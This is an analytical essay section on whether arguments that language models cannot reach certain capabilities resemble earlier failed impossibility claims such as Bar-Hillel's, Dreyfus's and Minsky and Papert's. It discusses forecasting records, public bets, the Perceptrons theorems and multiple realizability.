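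Past failures are evidence about the second figure, P(A | not I). To estimate it, one would list the capabilities that machines have acquired and count how many had faced an argument of this type. The list would have to include capabilities such as sorting records and finding routes on a map, as well as chess and translation. Few people argued from mechanism that computers could not sort records, so counting only the famous failures makes the figure look higher than it is. The first figure, P(A | I), is even harder to estimate because nobody has a list of impossible capabilities.

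The formula also limits what a bad record can show. If people offer an argument equally often against possible and impossible capabilities, the probability stays at 50%. It falls below that only if they offer the argument *more* often against possible ones, which would be strange. So even a terrible record makes an argument nearly worthless as evidence, but doesn't make its conclusion false. People who expect language models to reach general intelligence need evidence other than the failed claims of Bar-Hillel and Dreyfus.

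Deciding how finely to divide the arguments takes judgment. "It only predicts the next token" and a theorem about what a transformer can compute in one pass are both arguments from mechanism, but it would be unfair to trust the theorem less because of the slogan's poor record. If the proof is valid and its assumptions hold, P(A | not I) is zero. We can still doubt whether the assumptions hold and whether the claim goes further than the theorem, as happened when people extended the perceptron results to networks in general.

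### Failing to think of another way

The record is more informative if there is a reason arguments of this type go wrong. One likely reason concerns the necessity premise. Someone thinks of one way to achieve a capability, sees that the machine lacks what that way requires, and concludes that there is no other way because they cannot think of one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described this mistake in *Consciousness Explained* (1991) as "mistaking a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

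The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford developed a similar idea, the problem of unconceived alternatives, in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). Scientists often accept a theory because they have eliminated all its rivals. Elimination works only if the true theory was among the candidates, and Stanford argues from history that it often wasn't. For example, Charles Darwin thought that the parts of the body must send tiny particles to the reproductive organs, because he could not see how else offspring would resemble their parents. He apparently never considered that they might do so because parent and child both developed from the same inherited material.

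Stanford's problem is about explanations of nature, but it applies at least as well to engineering. A scientist needs to have thought of the one true explanation, whereas someone who claims that a machine can't do something has to rule out every design that might work. Dreyfus's belief that playing strong chess requires zeroing in is the clearest example of a claim that failed to do this.

This explanation doesn't fit every case. Bar-Hillel and Minsky and Papert had each noticed a route like the one that later worked, but thought it unpromising. They mistakenly treated undeveloped ideas as failed ones. That error is milder than Dennett's, but it is still a reason to distrust the necessity premise when its main support is that nobody has yet made an alternative work.

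A failed search is still evidence if people have searched hard enough. Suppose that a route exists and that researchers have a 5% chance of finding it each year. The chance that they miss it for three years is 0.95³, or 86%, so three years without success should raise an undecided person's belief in impossibility only from 50% to 54%. After 20 years, the chance of missing it is 36%, and that belief should reach 74%. The calculation assumes that the chance of success is the same every year. If progress depends on cheaper computing, later years count for more and early failures are weaker evidence. Skeptics who argue from a few years of disappointing results therefore have a weak case. The case against perpetual motion machines is very strong because it rests on centuries of failures and a well-tested physical law.

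### Scoring the skeptics

Forecasts with dates avoid the selection problem, and Gary Marcus has made many of them. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026*, he counted 16 of his 17 "high confidence" predictions for 2025 as correct. He had predicted, among other things, that AGI would not arrive, agents would remain unreliable and models would still make things up.

This is a good score, but short deadlines favour the skeptic. Suppose someone who thinks AGI is impossible predicts every January that it will not arrive that year, and it arrives in the twentieth year. They will have been right 19 times out of 20, despite being wrong about whether AGI was possible. A better test is whether the forecasts were more accurate than those of an ordinary well-informed person, who would also have doubted that AGI would arrive in 2025.

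Vague wording can also make it hard to tell whether a prediction failed. Marcus predicted that 2024 would bring "no massive advance (no GPT-5, or disappointing GPT-5)". OpenAI released no GPT-5 that year, but it did release o1, the first of its reasoning models. Marcus counted all seven of his 2024 predictions, including this one, as correct, while one critic gave him 3.25 out of seven.

The largest attempt to score Marcus's claims is *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026), which extracted 2,218 testable claims from 474 of his posts since May 2022. Claude and ChatGPT then judged the claims against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. They judged him right more often than wrong on claims that could be checked, and he did best on specific technical faults.

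Nobody verified those verdicts by hand. In an online discussion copied by the news aggregator frontpage, davegoldblatt conceded that having a language model judge claims about language models is circular. The ChatGPT check covered 164 themes, so many of the 2,218 claims probably repeat one another. A skeptic who writes a hundred times that models make things up has made only one correct point. That point also describes current systems, and its truth does not show that the fault is permanent. One commenter noted that the analysis marks Marcus wrong on his broader prediction that the industry would crash, though others thought it was too early to say.

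The roboticist Rodney Brooks has used a stricter method. In 2018 he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robotics, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year for 32 years, by which time he would be 95. Each says that something will happen by a certain date, no earlier than a certain date, or "not in my lifetime". The last category is a good way to make an impossibility claim testable. By his eighth review, published on 1 January 2026, Brooks had scored every prediction dated before 2030. He reports that 19 remain, five of them marked "not in my lifetime". He judges that his predictions held up well but were a little too optimistic. However, he is grading himself, and many of his predictions concern when products will be in wide use rather than what a mechanism can do.

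### Scoring everyone else

Most of the 12 predictions about 2025 that Jessica Taylor evaluated in *2025 in AI predictions* expected too much of AI. She marked ten of the 12 false, mostly false or likely false. Nine of those ten were too optimistic, including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would probably be smarter than any single human. The tenth was Taylor's own 2023 guess that models would still fail at puzzles like writing a 20-word sequence with certain repetitions, which was wrong because she had not foreseen reasoning models. She judged one of the remaining predictions partly correct and the other correct. The correct one was Marcus's prediction that no single system would do more than four of ten tasks he had chosen.

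Taylor warns that her sample is not representative, since people who expect dramatic progress are more likely to make striking short-term predictions. Some of the predictions also came with probabilities, such as one forecaster's 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics in 2025. That prediction failed, but 60% forecasts should fail four times in ten, so one failure shows little about the forecaster's judgment.

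Errors were much smaller in a larger survey where everyone answered the same questions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares 421 people's predictions with the year-end results. Most were early in their careers, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. The table gives their median forecasts.

| Question | Before the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
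|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

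Results for o3 released during the survey raised the FrontierMath score to 24% and the SWE-bench score to 72%, which made those two forecasts easier for people who knew of them. Even so, the group came close on most benchmarks, and its largest errors were underestimates. Forecasters who expected human-level machines after 2030 did slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

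These forecasters relied largely on past trends, and they did well without settling whether language models can really reason. Their success is consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' preference for models over judgment. But past trends don't show when a method will stop improving, and a correct argument from mechanism might. One year of good forecasts is not enough to show that such arguments are useless.

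Forecasters who expect fast progress have also continued to underestimate it. The essay *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a set of 19 software tasks that would each take a person more than eight hours. By February 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 could solve 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably.

### Putting money on it

A public bet requires both sides to agree on terms in advance. In June 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander bet a reader that image generators would learn within three years to draw complicated scenes correctly, such as a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder holding a key in its mouth. Generators at the time often confused which object belonged where, and Marcus took such mistakes as a sign that the generators did not understand how the parts of a sentence fit together. Scene Wiki's *Gary Marcus*, an index of Alexander's blog,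 lists his 2022 post *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. Readers objected that the pictures were not good enough, and Alexander agreed to wait. His second announcement, *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, came in 2025, so the skeptic's side did lose, but only after most of the three years had passed.

A more important bet is still open. Marcus made it in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten agreed tasks by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, learning almost any new video game within hours, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery with little or no human help. Brundage staked $20,000 and Marcus $2,000, and the money goes to charity.

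At those odds, the bet is fair to Brundage only if he has at least a 20/22, or 91%, chance of winning. Marcus needs only a 9% chance, so we can infer little about his confidence from his accepting the bet. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on the forecasting site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). That was before most of the results that now count against the skeptics, so the estimate may be badly out of date.

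Neither outcome of the bet would settle the argument from mechanism. Marcus wins if AI fails at just three of the ten tasks, which include writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays and making a Nobel-calibre discovery. Failure at those three by 2027 would show only that machines have not done them so far, which is the weakest sense of "cannot". If Brundage wins, people could still disagree about whether the successful systems are language models or something else built around them, because the terms don't restrict how the systems work.

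## Whether today's arguments differ in kind from the earlier ones

The record of failed impossibility claims counts against today's skeptics only as far as their arguments resemble the ones that failed. Skeptics can point to five apparent differences:

- Today's arguments concern one kind of system, not all computers.
- They rest on measured failures.
- Some of them are theorems.
- They come from people who work on AI.
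- Many deny only that language models will lead to capable machines, and accept that something else may.

The 1969 argument against neural networks had all five of these features and still failed, so their presence in today's arguments is not a good reason to set aside the record of earlier failures.

### The precedent of *Perceptrons*

In *Perceptrons*, Minsky and Papert (1969) picked "the simplest machines we could find" that clearly worked in parallel, defined them exactly and proved theorems that applied only to them. According to Papert (1988), in *One AI or Many?*, readers still took the book as proof that neural networks were finished, though it had shown "something much less than this". Some of today's arguments are broader. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues is meant to cover every method of learning from data, including those not yet invented.

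Earlier arguments also cited measured failures. Minsky and Papert report that perhaps a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons, with "generally disappointing" results. The machines did well on very simple problems but quickly got worse on harder ones, and making them larger seldom helped much. Apple's researchers reported something similar about reasoning models in 2025. Today's measurements are far better, though. Kambhampati's group tested models on hundreds of problems and changed one thing at a time, whereas Bar-Hillel could only estimate, "rather dogmatically", that five or six words in a 20-word Russian sentence would stay ambiguous. But even a careful measurement shows only what a system lacks now, and gives little evidence about whether some addition could supply it.

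As for theorems, the proof that a perceptron cannot recognise connected figures is as rigorous as anything in the current debate. One version, for units that each cover only a small area, takes a few lines. Consider four long figures that differ only at their ends. The original is in separate pieces. Changing the left end joins everything into one piece, and so does changing the right end, but changing both leaves separate pieces again. No unit is wide enough to cover both ends, so each change adds a fixed amount to the perceptron's total. If the original scores s, the left change adds a and the right change adds b, then correct answers for the first three figures require

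s ≤ θ, s + a > θ and s + b > θ

Both a and b are therefore positive, so the score of the figure with both changes, s + a + b, is also above the threshold θ. The perceptron wrongly classifies that figure as a single piece.

The book also contains a way around this limit. Yuxi Liu's guide to its mathematics describes a chapter showing that a small program that works in steps can easily test connectedness. A robot that moves around the picture and remembers two locations at a time can tell whether the figure is connected, however large the picture is. The limit on a single pass of a transformer is similar, since a machine that does everything in parallel fails at a task that can be done step by step, and a chain of thought lets the transformer work in steps.

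Minsky and Papert were also insiders. According to Papert, they had worked on perceptrons for years and first met at a conference where both presented papers on such machines. Even so, they sometimes took years to prove an intuition or to find that it was seriously flawed. This taught him to respect "the extraordinary difficulty of being sure" what a system can or cannot do. They also wrote in their introduction that the solemn experts who complained about exaggerated claims had, on balance, been much more wrong than the enthusiasts.

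Insiders know more, but they often have a stake in the result. Papert admits that there was "some hostility" behind his research with Minsky, and that they did it partly because they believed attempts to put neural networks to practical use were wasting money and effort. LeCun has founded a company to pursue a rival to language models. That is no reason to reject his argument, but it means his expertise is not independent evidence for it.

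### Denying a route and denying an outcome

An outcome-denial is the claim that no machine will ever do something, while a route-denial is the claim that a particular approach will not produce a machine that can. LeCun makes a route-denial, since he expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by other means.

Minsky and Papert did the same. They answered "Exactly the contrary!" to anyone who thought they opposed machines that learn. They thought a machine must start with a lot of structure to learn much at a reasonable speed, and they approved of Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which adjusted the weights of features suited to the game. *Artificial Intelligence Progress Report*, another document in Papert's archive, answers people who find it hard to imagine a program solving picture analogies from an intelligence test.

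Denying that one route leads to an outcome claims less than denying the outcome altogether, so it is more likely to be true. It remains true even if a different kind of machine succeeds. Yet the route that Minsky and Papert judged sterile was the one that worked. The distinction also matters less when the route is broad. Dreyfus denied only that digital computers would do certain things and allowed that another sort of machine might, but ruling out every digital computer leaves so few alternatives that it is nearly the same as denying the outcome.

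Some skeptics make a third, weaker kind of claim, that scaling is a bad bet. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, writes that he had long thought the bet on scaling "unlikely to succeed". In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, he calls hybrids of neural networks and symbolic programs "a stronger starting point" and asks whether the next trillion dollars should go to them instead. The record of failed impossibility claims has almost no bearing on this, because an approach can be possible and still be a bad way to spend a trillion dollars. The claim depends on how much progress each approach delivers for the money.

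### Eight arguments compared

The table sets the three old arguments beside five current ones.

| Argument | Target | Support for the necessity premise | What it denies | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel on translation | Any "imaginable" program | How readers understand "pen" | The outcome | Unedited translations as good as a qualified translator's |
| Dreyfus on chess | Programs for digital computers | A player's account of his thinking | A very wide route | A digital computer that plays good chess |
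| Minsky and Papert on neural networks | One layer, and by a guess many | Theorems for one layer | A route | A way to train many layers |
| Kambhampati's group on planning | Autoregressive language models | The view that planning is search | A route | Valid plans for new, renamed problems without outside help |
| Merrill and Sabharwal on reasoning | One pass of a transformer | A theorem and a standard assumption | A route | A flaw in the proof |
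| LeCun on world models | Models that learn mostly from text | How children and animals learn | A route | Such a model coping with new physical situations as people do |
| Bender and Koller on meaning | Models that learn only from strings | A definition of meaning | That the model grasps meaning | A better account of meaning |
| Van Rooij and colleagues on AGI | All learning from data | A theorem about arbitrary data | A very wide route | A practical learning method that produces AGI |

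The old failures showed that it is a mistake to conclude that there is no other way because nobody has found one. They should lower our confidence in each of the five arguments to the extent that it relies on this inference.

The argument about planning warrants strong doubt. Its fourth premise, that nothing added to the model would help, rested mainly on a few years of unsuccessful attempts with prompts, fine-tuning and self-criticism. Strong doubt in early 2024 has since proved justified, because reasoning models now solve most of the planning tasks in the test by Corrêa and colleagues. The proponents' narrower claim, about models that answer straight away, warranted much less doubt and has held up.

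LeCun's argument about world models should be heavily discounted too, since it closely resembles Bar-Hillel's. Both take something that everyone knows but hardly anyone writes down, such as the size of a toy box or what happens to an object on a moving table, and conclude that a machine without experience of the world won't know it. Both examples failed. The claim that physical skill is hard to learn from text should be discounted less, because gaps in performance on spatial reasoning tests support it independently.

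Earlier failed impossibility claims are no reason to doubt a valid proof, so they should not lower confidence in the theorem about a single pass. They do justify doubting people who claim more than such a proof shows.

Van Rooij and her co-authors stretch a proof about arbitrary data to cover human behaviour. The record of earlier failed impossibility claims adds little reason to doubt their argument, because anyone can check the proof and Guerzhoy has already found the gap in it. He compares their step from arbitrary data to human behaviour with a mistake about SAT, the problem of deciding whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes a logical formula true. SAT is hard in general but easy for formulas whose clauses have only two terms, so somebody has to examine a particular formula to find out whether it is hard. Nobody has examined human behaviour in this way. Guerzhoy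 also denies that the theorem sets a minimum difficulty for the real task. The proof makes the imaginary engineer's job easier in some respects, but may make it harder by requiring her method to work on any data.

The earlier failures also don't count against Bender and Koller's thesis about meaning, though for a different reason. Those failures were wrong predictions about performance, and the thesis makes no such prediction. Bender and Koller did make some predictions about performance, which failed.

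The table omits LeCun's argument about accumulating errors, which assumes, among other things, that a model cannot recover from a mistake. Some models now correct their own mistakes, which directly refutes that assumption, so there is no longer any need to discount the argument on the basis of earlier failed impossibility claims.

### Is it still a language model?

Premise 4 is that developers cannot add anything that would supply the missing feature *while keeping the system the same kind of system*. Since 2022 they have added chains of thought, reinforcement learning, tools and images. A skeptic can accept every success of the resulting systems and reply that these systems are no longer language models.

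Common usage does not support the skeptic here. Corrêa and colleagues call GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro large language models, and Keller and Eisenmann use the term for reasoning models and for models that process pictures and sound. But the name does not determine whether an argument applies. A better test is whether the system still works by the mechanism named in the argument's first premise. If it does, the addition has not changed the system's kind in any way that matters to that argument.

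By this test, the same addition can matter to one argument and not to another. LeCun's formula for errors applies to any model that produces one token after another, so it covers nearly all of today's systems, and their successes count against it. Bender and Koller's argument applies only to models trained on strings alone, so it doesn't cover a model that learned from pictures and human ratings. The theorem about a single pass stops applying once the model writes a chain of thought. Kambhampati's group named two mechanisms, constant time per token and output that resembles the training data. Reinforcement learning may change the second, but it doesn't change the first.

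A similar dispute concerned the word "perceptron". *Minsky & Papert's "Perceptrons"* (2017) describes the machine in their theorems as a simplified version of Rosenblatt's. Engineers now call an ordinary network with several layers a multilayer perceptron. The claim that perceptrons cannot compute parity is false if the word covers such networks, and if it doesn't, the claim is true but has no bearing on the networks people use. Minsky and Papert did not draw a clear line themselves, because they included a type of perceptron whose first-stage units are small perceptrons.

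### "Massive vindication"

Critics accuse skeptics of moving the goalposts, which means changing the standard for success after someone has met it. Marcus is the usual target, and he seems to classify reasoning models according to whether they succeed. In 2025, when Apple's study found that reasoning models failed on large puzzles, his *When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do* described them as the "newest variant" of large language models. The same year, his *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* counted the success of two reasoning models in favour of neurosymbolic hybrids.

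In an online discussion of that post, *o3 and Grok 4 accidentally vindicate neurosymbolic AI*, one reader summed up Marcus's reasoning as "Python is symbolic, so I was right all along!" The reader added that AI companies have been giving models Python interpreters since 2022, so if that is a victory for Marcus, it dates from then.

In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* (April 2026), Marcus made a similar claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Its leaked source code included a 3,167-line component with 486 branch points, full of the if-then rules typical of symbolic AI. He concluded that Claude Code is "NOT a pure LLM" and called its success "massive vindication".

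Marcus has a better defence than his critics allow. His preference for hybrids predates both o3 and Claude Code. It appears in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (Marcus, 2024), and he traces the idea to his 2001 book. His two uses of reasoning models may also be consistent, since a model that can run Python has a tool that the same model working alone lacks. The stronger view that some people attribute to him is harder to defend. *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?*, from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, says he believes that we need to "ditch LLMs" to build AGI. Claude Code can't vindicate that view, because a language model writes its code. But that wording comes from a podcast host rather than from Marcus.

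The presence of if-then rules also doesn't show that they explain the success, since nearly every large program has hundreds of them. Changing one part of a system while keeping the rest fixed can show how much that part contributes. The ARC-AGI-3 results come close to such an experiment, since scores rose sharply both when better models used the same harness and when the same model used a different one. Both parts therefore mattered, though the second harness helped by managing context, which is not obviously symbolic reasoning. The planning results are clearer because Corrêa and colleagues gave the models no tools, so the plans came from the model and its chain of thought.

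Both sides even claim some of the same systems. Marcus lists AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that writes proofs for a checker, among the successes of the hybrid approach. Keller and Eisenmann cite it as a method for training *language models* to do formal mathematics. Both descriptions are accurate for part of the system.

Kambhampati's group made a milder move when it called o1 an approximate reasoner, having called the language models it criticised earlier approximate retrievers. The group kept its earlier description of language models but gave up its prediction about what further training could do.

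Chollet did something in between. According to a summary of his August 2024 talk, *François Chollet on why LLMs won’t scale to AGI*, he attributed the models' apparent progress on their weak points to superficial, brittle fixes. That December, o3 did well on his test, ARC-AGI-1. Chollet wrote the next month, in a remark that the programmer Simon Willison reposted on his blog, that a system that passes the test shows "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that little can be inferred from this about how close it is to human intelligence. He was interpreting a test he had published five years earlier, and he accepted that the result counted against pure memorization, although a critic could say he was setting a new standard.

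Both believers and doubters can usually find support in a first success. A network that learned exclusive-or in the 1980s needed 2,232 rounds of training, although the task has only four cases. Papert remarked that a believer could point to its success and a doubter to its slowness. People can disagree in the same way about the cost of o3. Willison (2024), in *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB*, notes that the cheaper of two settings cost $6,677 for 400 public puzzles, or about $17 each.

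### What a claim should fix in advance

Most of these disputes would be shorter if the people making a claim had first settled a few things:

- *The system.* They should say which parts developers may change, and which change would make it a different kind of system.
- *The task.* The problems should be new, and someone without a stake in the result should choose them.
- *The standard.* This includes the score that counts as success, who or what checks the answers, and limits on cost and human help.
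- *The date.* Without one, the claim can fail but never succeed.
- *The credit.* They should say how they will tell which component was responsible, for example by running the system without it.

The following invented claim meets most of these conditions. By the end of 2028, no transformer that produces one token at a time, regardless of its training, will find the shortest plan for more than half of 100 new 50-block Blocksworld problems without calling other programs and for less than $100 per problem. A reasoning model could refute this claim only if it didn't call a classical planner, and nobody would need to argue about what "language model" means.

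Corrêa and colleagues fixed the system, the tasks and the method of checking, following guidelines that other researchers had proposed for testing language models on planning. But nobody had agreed beforehand what score would show that a model can plan. Their own wording varies a little: they write in one place that these models "might finally be able to plan" and in another that the question "is settling".

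### The same result from a different machine

Many replies to arguments from mechanism rely on multiple realizability, the idea that systems can work differently and still have the same capability. A sundial and a quartz watch both tell the time. If a capability is multiply realizable, we can't conclude that a machine lacks it just because the machine lacks some feature that gives people the capability. The classic example is Deep Blue, which played championship chess without noticing things the way the player Dreyfus described did.

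An argument from mechanism can also fail because the machine acquires the feature it was said to lack, in which case multiple realizability doesn't explain the failure. Keller and Eisenmann quote Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who claimed in 1976 that a system that manipulates symbols has "the necessary and sufficient means for general intelligent action". Newell and Simon were two of AI's leading optimists, so skeptics are not the only people who have claimed that intelligence requires a particular mechanism. Nobody builds symbols into a language model, but researchers have found intermediate states inside models that behave much like symbols, such as the one for Texas that comes between Dallas and Austin. If these states count as symbols, Newell and Simon may still be right that intelligence needs symbols, and would be wrong only if they thought that someone had to build them in.

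Multiple realizability does not show that any particular machine has a capability, or even that a machine could have it. Searle, for instance, denies that understanding is multiply realizable in this way, so his opponents can't assume that it is. Multiple realizability also gives no reason to expect that a machine with one human ability will have others, though we tend to expect this because human abilities usually occur together.

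Two tasks that seem similar to people can differ greatly in difficulty for a different mechanism, as Minsky and Papert showed with perceptrons. A figure is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. A perceptron can test whether a black figure is convex with units that each look at only three points, because a white point on the line between two black ones shows that it is not. Testing whether a figure is connected takes units that each look at many hundreds of points on a 100 by 100 grid, though the task may seem no harder to a person. Papert later wrote that he and Minsky had stopped asking whether neural networks were good and started asking what they were good for.

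Language models have shown similar splits. In a common test of whether someone can track other people's beliefs, a character finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. Keller and Eisenmann describe a 2023 study by Tomer Ullman in which GPT-3.5 passed such tests but often failed when the bag was transparent, though the character could then see the popcorn. A child who passed the first version would probably pass the second. Later work found that many of these errors went away when the prompt spelled out what a transparent bag implies. So the standard test was not enough to show that the model had everything a child has, and its errors on the altered version may not have come from an inability to represent beliefs.

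Success at chess or mathematics therefore does not guarantee success at unbounded tasks, those with no fixed rules or clear end, such as running a school. The mechanism gives a reason to expect a gap, because reinforcement learning works best when a program can quickly mark each attempt right or wrong, as it can for proofs, plans and code. Nobody can mark a head teacher's decisions that way, and the effects may take years to appear. The results in physics fit this pattern, since the best models do much better on textbook problems than on whole research tasks.

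However, the comparison with chess programs supports skeptics less than it used to. Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas one language model can translate, plan, write programs and prove theorems. Each new ability makes it less likely that the next one needs something entirely different. But most of these abilities involve text and answers that someone can check, so they are weaker evidence that a model could run a school than that it could learn another branch of mathematics.
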